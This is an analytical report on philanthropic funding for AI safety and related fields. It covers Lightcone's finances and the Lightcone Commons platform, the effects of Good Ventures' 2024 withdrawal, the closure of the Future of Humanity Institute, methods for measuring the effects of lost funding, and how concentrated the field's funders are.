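Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw before Good Ventures announced anything. According to *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023), Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Lightcone totaling $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. This fits Habryka's complaint that Open Philanthropy had lost interest in all his projects except LessWrong.

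Open Philanthropy's larger grant was worth about $1.3 million a year. In an appeal posted on the funding platform Manifund around early 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure budgeted $1.4 million a year for LessWrong and related online work, so the grant could have paid for nearly all of it. The June 2024 decision ruled out a renewal. Habryka understood the exclusion to cover any organisation that did almost any rationality community building, even as a fraction of its work.

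Open Philanthropy might not have renewed Lightcone's funding even if Good Ventures had stayed. Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on its grants to Lightcone, wrote in a comment on the November 2024 appeal that Good Ventures left the area before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to continue funding Lightcone, or by how much, and that he was not sure what it would have decided. The June decision therefore probably cost Lightcone at most about $1.3 million a year.

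Rose judged that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety, and he thought Lightcone could reasonably be among the best options for donors who shared its goals. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people it thought were doing promising work, and used their answers to estimate each programme's cost per unit of benefit to respondents' careers. The estimates were $46 for LessWrong, $88 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism together with the EA Forum.

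Rose cautioned that the survey was poor at detecting harm, because it reached people whom such programmes had helped. He also thought extra money did less for LessWrong than for many other grantees, because users write most of the site's content. If he was right, a good programme could lose a large grant without its readers noticing much difference.

### Why Lightspeed Grants stopped

Lightcone ran Lightspeed Grants in 2023, mostly with Tallinn's money. The programme gave away about $8 million, less than the $9.6 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected. It combined the judgements of several evaluators using software that Lightcone had built with the fund. Habryka wanted other wealthy donors to be able to use the same system, which could have made the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy.

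Lightcone asked Open Philanthropy to fund the cost of developing and running Lightspeed, but not its grants. By Habryka's account, it received almost nothing. He said he stopped working on Lightspeed in substantial part because Open Philanthropy cut Lightcone's funding in 2023 for everything except LessWrong. The June 2024 decision therefore did not end Lightspeed, although it made a revival harder to fund.

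A commenter thought it natural for Tallinn to cover these costs, since he was the main donor using the system. Habryka agreed this was not a crazy position. He was more troubled by the discouragement he had picked up over the years from Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry if they had dissuaded Habryka. Open Philanthropy's side of this dispute does not seem to be public.

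Lightcone's difficulty was also partly of its own making, because Habryka's work on funding programmes reduced the number that could support it. He felt uncomfortable applying for money from a programme that Lightcone ran. Because he helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, Lightcone had never applied to that fund or to the EA Infrastructure Fund either.

### Paying for Lightcone with donations

Private donors kept Lightcone going in 2023. Buterin and McCaleb gave $1 million each, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000. These gifts fit Habryka's argument about what had attracted such donors to the field.

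By November 2024, Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and needed about $3 million for the next twelve months. It had persuaded its lender to postpone a $1 million interest payment from November to March, so it would owe two payments in the same year. It offered to put donors' names on benches and gardens at Lighthaven, and one donor started the appeal with $150,000.

It raised what it needed. In December 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that its net spending for the year had matched its donations almost exactly:

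| Item in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven's costs, including that year's interest | $3.6M |
| Lighthaven's revenue | −$3.2M |
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7M |
| Interest postponed from 2024 | $1.0M |
| Total paid for by donations | $3.1M |

Small donors provided part of this. Mid-year grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund allowed Lightcone to pay the overdue interest without a loan.

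For 2026 Lightcone needed about $2 million to continue as it was, and hoped for $3 million. If it raised less than $1.4 million and had no firm commitments for more, Habryka expected to close the organisation, sell Lighthaven and find a home for LessWrong's archive. By June 2026 the donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155, about $57,000 above that threshold, though the page may not include gifts made by other routes.

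### What Lightcone cut

Lightcone said its annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million. Most of that drop probably came from finishing the renovation. Excluding construction, its spending had averaged about $2.3 million a year between 2020 and early 2023, so by that measure the organisation did not shrink. But its mortgage now takes $1 million of its budget each year, which leaves less for staff and projects.

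Lightcone counted almost twice as many LessWrong users in 2025 as in the year before, and about 65% more visits and page views. It also built the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, and counted more than 9 million views. Lighthaven had its busiest year. Much of the extra traffic probably reflects growing public interest in AI, and Lightcone said that the many new submissions to LessWrong contained a great deal of machine-written text. One critic of the 2025 appeal argued that LessWrong could run on much less than Lightcone spends.

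Other work suffered more. The Lightcone Offices closed in early 2023, though other Berkeley organisations that had copied the format went on offering similar space. Lightcone said it did less in 2025 to improve how the field distributes money, largely because it lacked the funds. Habryka hoped this work would bring in new donors.

Lightcone took on some new work that needed little additional money. In 2025 it became the home of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which members of the Long-Term Future Fund had set up to fund only AI work. It also lent its charitable status to several smaller projects, which received about $1 million in donations that year. In 2026 Manifund and Lightcone started Surplus, a twelve-week incubator for companies that aim to benefit the public. They expected to find customers and investors independent of Good Ventures among Anthropic's employees and at the OpenAI Foundation,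 the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

### Lightcone Commons

In the summer of 2026, Lightcone returned to the idea behind Lightspeed Grants with a larger platform, Lightcone Commons. Habryka thought that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had been too cautious and too opinionated about which grants it allowed, as he said in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. The new platform would accept applications from charities, companies and individuals, and anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year could join as a funder. The announcement listed these tentative pledges for the first round:

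| Funder | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M, if other funders give $10M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5M |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $5M between them |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2M |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2M |
| Two named individuals | about $0.3M between them |

The round may need Moskovitz's money to reach its planned size. The pledges from everyone except Tallinn add up to about $14.3 million, or $9.3 million without Moskovitz. The lower total is just short of Tallinn's condition, although the anonymous donors might give more than their minimum. The list is also less varied than it looks, since Lightcone houses one of the funds on it and Habryka helps manage another.

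Each evaluator on the platform ranks the applicants in the order they would fund them, and says how much each should get before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Funders can do this themselves, or rank the evaluators and let the ones they trust decide. When two funders want to support the same project, the software splits the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

Suppose Tallinn has $10 million to give and Moskovitz has $5 million. Tallinn would give a project up to $100,000, and Moskovitz would give it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, so Tallinn pays about $67,000 and Moskovitz about $33,000. Moskovitz then pays the last $50,000 alone.

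Without Moskovitz, Tallinn would have paid the whole $100,000. The $33,000 Tallinn saves goes to the next project on his list, which could be one Moskovitz would never fund. No funder can veto another's grants. By sharing the cost of projects they both like, Moskovitz may indirectly free up money for the kinds of work that Good Ventures stopped funding.

The arrangement makes Moskovitz one of several large donors, as he wanted in 2024, and resembles his abandoned plan to endow an independent regrantor. On Lightcone Commons he can choose each project himself or pick whose judgement to follow, and he can withdraw before the round ends. The evaluators for the first round include Habryka and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who founded LessWrong, but Moskovitz does not have to follow either.

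His participation does not mean that Good Ventures will fund Lightcone again. The platform charges a 3% fee, or less for large funders, so a $5 million contribution would provide at most $150,000 to run the platform. That is about a ninth of what Open Philanthropy's last grant for LessWrong provided each year.

In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI and one of the evaluators, wrote that he expected the first round to give away about $20 million. Moskovitz might give $10 million over the first year if that round goes well. Lightcone planned to announce the recommendations around 23 October 2026, so in early October the pledges had not yet become grants.

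### Digital minds

Most of the money that digital minds research lost was funding researchers had hoped to receive. Moskovitz understood that the subject needed little money at that stage, so another donor should have been able to take over easily.

Rethink Priorities, the research group that reported a probable loss in 2024, raised some replacement money within a few months but had no long-term commitments. It worried mainly about what would happen after the next year or two. Good Ventures had also dropped the group's insect welfare work in the same month, but another foundation promised to sustain that work through 2026, so the group could plan it further ahead.

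Two other funders have since become important for work on digital minds. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, now runs a Digital Minds Fund. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, lists three priorities in AI safety, which are the welfare of AI systems, misuse, and cooperation between advanced systems. By rough estimates, Longview directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and Macroscopic about $30 million.

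Neither figure shows how much went to digital minds, and both funders support much other work. A few per cent of their combined total would exceed $1 million a year, probably enough to support several researchers. The two funders could have replaced what Good Ventures might have given, but no public count of grants or staff shows whether they did.

AI companies also began to pay for some of this research. In October 2025 Anthropic was advertising for a researcher on model welfare, the question of whether its own AI systems have interests that matter, at a salary of $315,000 to $340,000. That is about twice what the Future Fund had promised Kettnaker for his whole doctorate. A company's researchers can study systems that outsiders cannot fully examine, but their employer has a commercial interest in the answers, so they only partly replace independent groups such as Rethink Priorities.

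### Right-of-centre AI policy

No organisation seems to have said publicly that it lost a Good Ventures grant for right-of-centre AI policy. Groups that expected a refusal had little reason to apply, so the effect would mainly be grants that were never made.

One participant in the 2024 debate gave a language model the list of Open Philanthropy's grants for that year and asked it to find any to right-leaning American policy groups. They concluded that there were probably none, at least in public, but admitted that they might have worded the question badly and that less than a year had passed since the change. When they asked for left-leaning grants instead, the model's answer included work on animals and global health. Another commenter objected that the debate was not about such work, which makes the first result hard to trust as well. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for 2025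 or 2026.

Muehlhauser had said his team could recommend good projects in this area to other donors, but no public total exists for such grants. Lightcone considered doing policy work itself after the 2024 election. Habryka thought it was better placed than most AI safety groups to deal with a conservative administration because it had never attached itself to either party. In 2025, though, it mainly built websites for others, including the one for *AI 2027*. Lightcone said the US vice president had read *AI 2027*, so ideas from the excluded community had one way to reach a Republican government. Lightcone also built the site for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party, so its policy record is not especially right-of-centre.

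### Macrostrategy

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the best-known macrostrategy institution, closed in April 2024. Good Ventures did not announce its withdrawal until June, so the withdrawal did not cause the closure. The university had stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds, and a lack of donors was not the main cause.

Habryka wanted to build a successor at Lighthaven and jokingly called it an "FHI of the West". The FTX lawsuit held this up because a new institute inside Lightcone would have shared its legal troubles. After the settlement, he planned to start again slowly. In late 2024 Lighthaven had six resident researchers, working on AI alignment and other subjects, but no institute. The 2022 collapse delayed the work more clearly than the 2024 withdrawal did.

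Open Philanthropy had a few people working on similar questions, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Habryka considered its team the closest remaining equivalent to the Oxford institute, though he doubted that a grantmaker was the right place for such research. There seems to be no published list of the macrostrategy projects that Good Ventures declined between June 2024 and October 2025, so the size of the loss is unknown.

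### The change of October 2025

On 1 October 2025, Berger announced in an EA Forum comment that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds. Open Philanthropy had not decided which team would handle the proposals or whether to invite applications publicly. Good Ventures would judge each proposal in macrostrategy and right-of-centre AI policy separately "for now". Berger hoped to publish clearer limits later.

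He added that "we don't think any of this is a huge update", since Open Philanthropy was working more with other donors and could direct money to good projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures. His reasoning was more plausible in October 2025 than it would have been in June 2024, when that work had only just begun to grow. In the months after the withdrawal, a project that Good Ventures would not fund had fewer other funders to approach.

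The announcement may have mattered more to researchers than Berger's remark implied, because a public change of policy could weaken any chilling effect even if Good Ventures gave little. Any such change would show in the number of applications, but Open Philanthropy has not published application numbers by subject.

Berger did not mention the rationality community. Two months later, Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, still appeared to have "some kind of blacklist" for Lightcone. In the meantime, the British government's research agency ARIA and AI companies had started new programmes for AI safety research, but he said they could pay only for research, not for the infrastructure that supports it. Lightcone was more isolated than the digital minds researchers, who had gained new funders and regained access to their old one.

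Comparing the digital minds field before and after October 2025 would not isolate the effect of Good Ventures' renewed interest. Longview, Macroscopic and the AI companies had all started or expanded their own work by then, so any growth could be due to their work or to Good Ventures'. There is also no separate public total for what Good Ventures has given the subject since.

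## How to tell the effect of lost money from other causes

As with digital minds, it is hard to know what effect either withdrawal had on any group. A group that shrank after losing a grant might have shrunk anyway, and one that grew might have grown faster if it had kept the grant.

Measuring the effect of lost money means comparing what a group did with what it would have done if the money had continued, which researchers call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it, usually from similar groups that kept their money.

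### Difference-in-differences

The standard method for this is difference-in-differences. Suppose that ten research groups lose their main grant at the end of 2022 and ten others keep theirs. The average number of staff in each set is as follows (all the numbers in this example are invented):

| | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that lost the grant | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Groups that kept it | 12 | 15 | +3 |

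The first row alone suggests that losing the grant shrank each group by one person, but this leaves out the growth of the whole field. The 2024 figures alone suggest a reduction of six people, but they don't account for the groups in the first row being smaller to begin with. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other, which gives −1 − 3 = −4. On this estimate, a typical group would have grown from 10 people to 13 if it had kept its grant, but it shrank to 9.

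The estimate depends on the parallel trends assumption, that the groups that lost grants and the comparison groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had lost a grant. The two sets don't have to be the same size or equally good. Researchers can't prove the assumption, but they can check whether the two sets changed by similar amounts for several years before the loss.

The method also fails if the loss affects the groups that kept their grants. The FTX collapse did affect them, because it led Open Philanthropy to raise its funding bar. If the groups in the second row would otherwise have grown by five people instead of three, the true effect of the loss was six people, but the method gives only four. Comparing the Future Fund's grantees with Open Philanthropy's would therefore probably understate the damage.

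Survivorship bias, which arises when a researcher counts only the groups that still exist, can hide the damage completely. Suppose that every group in the first row started with 10 people, that three of them closed, and that the other seven now employ 90 people in total. The average is 9 if the closed groups count as zero. The seven survivors average almost 13, so they grew by about three people, just like the groups that kept their grants. A researcher who found the groups through their current websites would conclude that losing the grant had made no difference. Studies of the Future Fund's grantees are especially prone to this error, because many grantees were individuals or new projects that left little trace when they stopped.

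### Comparison groups for 2022

The Future Fund chose 69 proposals from its open call and turned down more than 1,600. The team picked the proposals it thought best, so the two groups probably differed in ways that would have affected their later progress. Comparing the applicants who only just succeeded with those who only just failed would be a fairer test than comparing the two full groups, but it requires the team's scores or rankings, which it never published.

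The rejected applicants had no grant to lose, so comparing them with the winners after November 2022 would show whether a promise of money that lasted a few months left people better or worse off than no promise. It would not isolate the effect of losing a grant. Some winners may have ended up worse off, such as those who gave up jobs.

To isolate the effect of losing the money, a researcher could compare grant winners who had been paid by 11 November with those who had not. If payment dates depended mostly on paperwork, the two groups should be similar. But grants to universities may have taken longer to pay than grants to individuals. The winners who had been paid also faced the risk that a court would demand the money back, so the comparison would measure the harm of losing a grant only relative to the harm of that risk.

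The regranting trial had a better design because the fund decided partly at random who got a budget and who could only recommend grants. The trial was meant to test whether giving people their own budgets produced good grants, but it could also have helped measure the effect of losing money. If chance gave only one of two similar people a budget, their contacts were probably similar too, but the contacts of the person with the budget were more likely to receive money and then lose it. A researcher would need to know who was in each group and which places the fund filled at random, and none of this is public.

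When the fund published its progress report in June 2022, a reader asked how much data it was collecting for this purpose and suggested reassessing applications a few years later, including rejected ones. Nobody seems to have done so since the team resigned.

Archived copies of the fund's website list the grants it made public, and the bankruptcy estate must have payment dates, because it needed them to decide which payments it could most easily recover. A researcher could still use these records to trace the grantees and ask the people involved what happened. But the fund chose only 15 AI proposals from its open call, so that sample would be very small. If half of all such projects normally survive for two years, chance alone could move the survival rate among 15 of them by about 25 percentage points in either direction, so only a very large effect would be detectable.

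### What else changed after November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The public interest that followed brought donors, applicants and job offers to AI safety, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make the collapse look less harmful than it was. Difference-in-differences removes an influence that affects both sets of groups equally, so a researcher should compare AI grantees with other AI groups. The Future Fund's 30 grants on biological risks and recovery from catastrophe would make a poor comparison, because ChatGPT helped those fields much less. Even within AI, well-known organisations were probably better placed to benefit from the attention than the newcomers the fund had sought out.

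Soon afterwards, in April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, the same month the United States announced its own institute. The British sum was about four times what the Future Fund had committed to AI. It paid mainly for the government's own work, so it did not replace small grants to independent researchers, but it created jobs that some of them could take.

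AI companies were also hiring, so a researcher who left an independent project for a company in 2023 may have left because the grant was lost or because the company offered a better salary. Departures from similar groups that kept their funding would show how many people were leaving for other reasons. The measured effect also depends on whether a study counts projects or people. If a project ended because its only member joined a government institute, the number of projects fell but the number of people working on AI safety stayed the same. The FTX collapse could therefore have ended many projects while the number of people in the field rose.

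Damage to reputations is harder to separate from lost money because FTX's collapse caused both. Effective altruist organisations that had never taken FTX money suffered mainly from the scandal, while grantees with no connection to the movement suffered mainly from the lost money. Comparing each kind with similar groups that suffered neither would give separate estimates. But most of the known grantees outside the movement, such as ProPublica and the Ottawa Heart Institute, did not work on AI and had other large sources of income, so the evidence about money alone would come mostly from organisations that were unlikely to fail.

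The threat of clawbacks was also part of the shock. The lawsuit against Lightcone would have harmed its work even if another donor had replaced every dollar. A comparison for 2022 could therefore measure only the combined effect of lost money, legal trouble and scandal.

### Why the 2024 withdrawal is harder to study

Without a list of the areas Good Ventures left, a researcher can't be sure which groups lost support. If the researcher counts some of those groups among the ones that kept it, the two sets will look more alike than they were, and the estimated effect will be too small.

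The donors also chose which areas to leave partly because they had low conviction in them. Difference-in-differences can account for their doubts about the quality of the work, because lasting differences in quality cancel out. But if other funders lost interest at the same time, the method would attribute all of the slower growth to Good Ventures' withdrawal.

The starting date is also unclear, because some groups, including Lightcone, had begun to lose support before June 2024. A study that treated 2023 as the last normal year would include losses in its baseline and miss part of the effect.

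For digital minds, the choice between numbers and percentages could reverse the result. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the field grew from 4 researchers to 6 while a comparison field grew from 50 to 60. Digital minds appears to have fallen behind if we count people, since it gained two against ten, but to have pulled ahead if we use percentages, since it grew by 50% against 20%. When growing fields start at such different sizes, their trends can't be parallel in both numbers and percentages, and a new field has too little history to show which assumption is right.

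Grant records also can't show any chilling effect, because a project that nobody proposed appears in no database.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024 looks like the result of a funding shock. The institute worked on the long-run future, had Open Philanthropy as its largest funder, and closed 17 months after FTX failed and two months before Good Ventures announced its withdrawal. Anyone who compared the macrostrategy institutions of 2023 with those of 2025 would find the best-known one missing and might blame Good Ventures.

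The Future of Humanity Institute had money that it could not spend. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a final report by one of its longest-serving researchers, a large part of the second grant remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, had little capacity to process new appointments and then froze them. The faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds in 2020, more than a year before the Future Fund opened. It decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute gave the same dates and blamed "administrative headwinds" in the faculty.

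The journalist Tom Ough, who interviewed many of the people involved for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, found that staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level by June 2022, when the Future Fund was still making grants. During the pandemic, a donor had offered to pay to expand the institute's COVID-19 forecasting, but the university's procedures made the money too difficult to accept. The institute also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university to give it more independence, which its staff said was badly received.

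The faculty's reasons for acting are less clear. Institute staff described a slow bureaucracy that took 308 emails to pay one small, approved grant into their account. Others blamed the institute. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 and wrote that its director, Nick Bostrom, had neglected relations with the university. In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, along with an apology, and the university suspended him while it investigated. It cleared him that August. Bostrom told Ough that the university gave its limited capacity to manage the institute as the reason for closing it, and denied that the email had played any part. The freeze began before he published the email, so the email can't explain it, but it may have made a rescue less likely. Oxford's public statement said only that it regularly reviews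 how it organises research, so most of the detail comes from the institute's side. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, attributed the closure to the faculty, but the closing statement it quoted also came from the institute's side.

FTX may have had a small effect. Ough reported that Bankman-Fried's rise had seemed very promising to people at the institute and that his fraud hurt their reputation by association. A rich new donor might have made it easier to leave Oxford. But the staff had considered leaving and were reluctant mainly because they valued the Oxford name, so lack of money does not seem to have kept them there.

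The Global Priorities Institute, which studied how to do the most good, belonged to the same Oxford faculty as the Future of Humanity Institute and was also funded by Open Philanthropy, which recommended a further £2.4 million for its running costs after a grant in February 2023. It was still open when the Future of Humanity Institute closed, so the faculty's rules did not make closure inevitable. Ough suggested that academics could more easily recognise the Global Priorities Institute's work as scholarship. A comparison of two institutes is weak evidence, but it suggests that the Future of Humanity Institute's relationship with its faculty contributed to its closure.

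The Global Priorities Institute then closed too, at the end of July 2025, and its website gives no reason. An earlier exchange shows the risk of assuming that it closed for lack of money. An outsider had inferred from Open Philanthropy's grants page that the institute was short of money, and its departing director replied that it had other funders and that the dates of grants did not match the years it spent them. She agreed that money was less plentiful than before, but said the institute had cut back a fellowship programme mainly because it took too much of its researchers' time.

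### Sudden funding loss in other sciences

Economists have better data on university research in the United States, where they can link grants to the tax records of the people the grants paid. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) uses such records to study delays at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The agency's standard grant lasts four or five years, after which the head of the laboratory must apply to renew it. The paper covers only grants that the agency renewed. In about a fifth of cases, the new money arrived more than 30 days after the old money ran out. The paper compares people in those laboratories with people in laboratories whose money arrived on time.

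Their main sample covered about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that had only one such grant. After a gap, these people were 3 percentage points more likely to have no recorded job in the United States, an increase of about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. About half of the extra people without a recorded US job seem to have left the country, since they did not appear in the 2020 census. The increase was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, while there was no detectable effect on the employment of faculty members. Those who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less than their peers. That figure covers only people who had a job there in every year after the gap, and the economists needed extra assumptions to treat it as an effect of the gap.

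People in laboratories with several grants had no measurable change in employment or earnings. This also supports the economists' claim that the funding gap caused the harm, because most other explanations would apply to both kinds of laboratory. The weakest point in their argument is that proposals needing several attempts were more likely to arrive late, so the interrupted laboratories may have been doing less promising work. But the results held when the economists compared grants that had needed the same number of attempts.

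In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues studied deeper cuts to whole subjects. They looked for federal programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered, with no large change in the two years before. Such cuts are more likely to come from budget politics than from a subject running out of ideas. The study used data from 22 universities from 2001 to 2017 and compared about 1,300 researchers who depended on the affected programmes with 16,700 who did not.

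The affected researchers published about 15% fewer papers, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more often cited. Their chance of founding a high-tech company, which averaged only 0.23% a year, fell by about 80% of that average. Their chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled from a similarly low level, but the extra patents tended to be less influential. Total funding fell by 14%, less than federal funding, because private money replaced some of the loss. In fields that received any private money, it rose by 29%. The economists thought the change of funder explained much of the pattern, since companies often claim rights to the results of research they fund, while federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish or start a business.

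The two papers share two authors and draw on the same collection of university grant records, so they are not fully independent. Their evidence also comes largely from established American laboratories, and Babina and colleagues could count only publications in a biomedical database. AI safety in 2023 was a young field with a strong job market, so a researcher who lost a grant was more likely to find other work than a laboratory technician was. The FTX collapse was harsher in other ways. The medical grants eventually arrived, but the Future Fund never paid the rest of the money it had promised, and the medical laboratories faced no scandal or lawsuits. The size of the effects therefore can't be carried over to AI safety.

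The patterns in these studies probably apply to AI safety too. Tham and colleagues found that gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that much of the damage happens early. In one laboratory, a technician had already taken another job by the time the money came. Money from Open Philanthropy, which paused for about a month and invited FTX grantees to apply, may therefore have come too late for some people, even if it later approved their grants. The finding about laboratories with several grants also fits what happened to the Alignment Research Center, which had other donors and carried on, and to Kettnaker, who had none and left Cambridge. If AI companies replace some of the lost philanthropic money, as they have begun to do for digital minds, Babina and colleagues' results are a reason to check what kind of research the companies pay for and how much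 of it they publish, as well as how many researchers they employ.

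## How to measure dependence on a few funders, and how to reduce it

Having several grants protected people in the American medical laboratories when one grant came late. Having several funders may protect AI safety in the same way, but the number of funders is a poor measure of that protection, because funders differ enormously in size and several may lose money or change their minds at the same time.

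### Three measures of dependence

The simplest measure of dependence is the largest funder's share of all the money, but it ignores how the rest is divided. A field where one funder gives 60% and another gives 40% scores the same as one where one funder gives 60% and forty others give 1% each.

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure competition in a market, is the sum of the squares of every funder's share. A field where one funder gives 60% and another gives 40% scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A field where one funder gives 60% and forty others give 1% each scores 0.6² + 40 × 0.01² = 0.364. A field with a single funder scores 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same score, which is about 1.9 for the first field and 2.7 for the second.

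Replaceability is whether another funder would step in after a loss, and how fast. Funding totals give only a rough idea of it. If a funder with share *s* of the total leaves, the others must multiply their giving by 1/(1 − *s*) to fill the gap, so they must double it to replace a funder that gave half the money. For a single group, how fast a replacement arrives matters as much as whether one does. If a group has reserves worth *m* months of its full budget and loses a funder that covered a share *s* of that budget, it can continue for *m*/*s* months, assuming its costs and other income stay the same. Six months of reserves would last seven and a half months after the loss of an 80% funder, and fifteen months after the loss of a 40% funder.

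Public estimates from the summer of 2026 are good enough for a rough calculation of the first two measures:

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M |
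| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10M | $10M |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3M | $3M |
| **Total** | **$554M** | **$1,793M** |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 56% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Equivalent number of equal funders | 1.8 | 2.7 |

(The estimates give only one figure each for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so the table uses it for both years.)

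Three new funders appear in 2026, but the field moves only from the equivalent of about two equal-sized funders to fewer than three. If Coefficient Giving stopped, the others would have had to give 3.6 times as much to replace it in 2025, and would have to give 2.3 times as much in 2026. Individual groups can depend on one funder more than the field as a whole does. By one estimate from early 2025, many AI safety organisations got about 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures.

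### How far to trust the totals

The apparent improvement in 2026 rests largely on two guesses. The $350 million for Longview comes from a running total on its website, which rose by $177 million between the end of 2025 and June 2026, doubled to cover a full year. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is a guess at one part of the $1 billion it planned to give to all causes, and its programme on "AI resilience" also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving's share in 2026 would be 65%. If Longview also directed nothing more after June, that share would be 73%, and the field would be as concentrated as it was in 2025.

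Coefficient Giving's own figures are uncertain too. The $400 million counts only public grants from two of its funds, so the true total is probably higher. The $1 billion is better supported, because *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from inside the organisation, gives about the same figure for AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures alone, with more to come from other donors.

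Double counting matters little. Coefficient Giving has funded BlueDot, for example, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some grants through Manifund. But removing the four small funders most likely to pass on other funders' money changes Coefficient Giving's share in 2026 by less than one percentage point.

The list's omissions matter much more. It leaves out governments, companies and the Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, which gave over $60 million across all its causes in 2025. In an earlier tally for 2024, Open Philanthropy gave $64 million of the $88 million that came from philanthropy, or 72%. Adding $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and about $13 million from grant programmes set up by AI companies reduces its share to 57%. Including what the companies spent on their own safety researchers would reduce it much further, but independent groups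 can't apply for that money, so it belongs in the total only if the question is who pays for AI safety research of any kind.

Even estimates of the field's size differ widely. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropy for climate change, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times philanthropy for AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, at least five times the $88 million in the tally. Coefficient Giving did not show its calculation, but it presumably counted private grants and many kinds of work that the tally left out. A change in concentration from one year to the next therefore means little unless the figures for both years define the field the same way.

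### Whether more funders means more independence

The Herfindahl index doesn't account for correlation between funders. If funders gain and lose money together, a grantee with ten of them may be hardly safer than a grantee with two. Suppose *n* funders give equal amounts, their giving is equally variable, and the correlation between any two is *ρ*. The grantee's income is then only as stable as it would be with *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent funders. For ten funders and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. Adding more funders with the same correlation can never raise the number above 1/*ρ*, which here is 2.

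The field went through a mild version of a shared loss in 2022. FTX failed, donors who held cryptocurrency lost money, and a fall in Meta's share price reduced the money behind Open Philanthropy. The risk that funders now share is a fall in the value of AI companies.

The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case, because its wealth is its stake in OpenAI. Anthropic's giving is also tied to its share price. After the company went public in November 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and that employees had pledged stock worth about $23 billion, which the company would match with about $53 billion more. At $95 a share, the price early in the first day of trading, these commitments were worth about $156 billion. Four days later, at $87.64, they were worth $144 billion. The $12 billion difference was more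 than 20 times what all the funders in the table gave to AI safety in 2025.

The company's board may also add another 2% of its shares to the Public Benefit Fund each time Anthropic's value rises by half, so the fund could hold more shares, each worth more, when the company does well. The seven founders have separately promised 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but Anthropic told investors that these pledges were "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

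Only some of this money will go to AI safety, and nobody knows how much. If 1% of what employees had pledged, including the match, went to AI safety in a single year, that would be about $760 million, nearly as much as all funders except Coefficient Giving together expected to give in 2026. But most employees have to wait until the spring of 2027 to sell or give away the bulk of their shares, and the founders may have to wait until that November. Donor-advised funds don't have to pay out anything each year, so money can stay in them much longer. A group that lost its main grant in late 2026 could not count on any of this to replace it.

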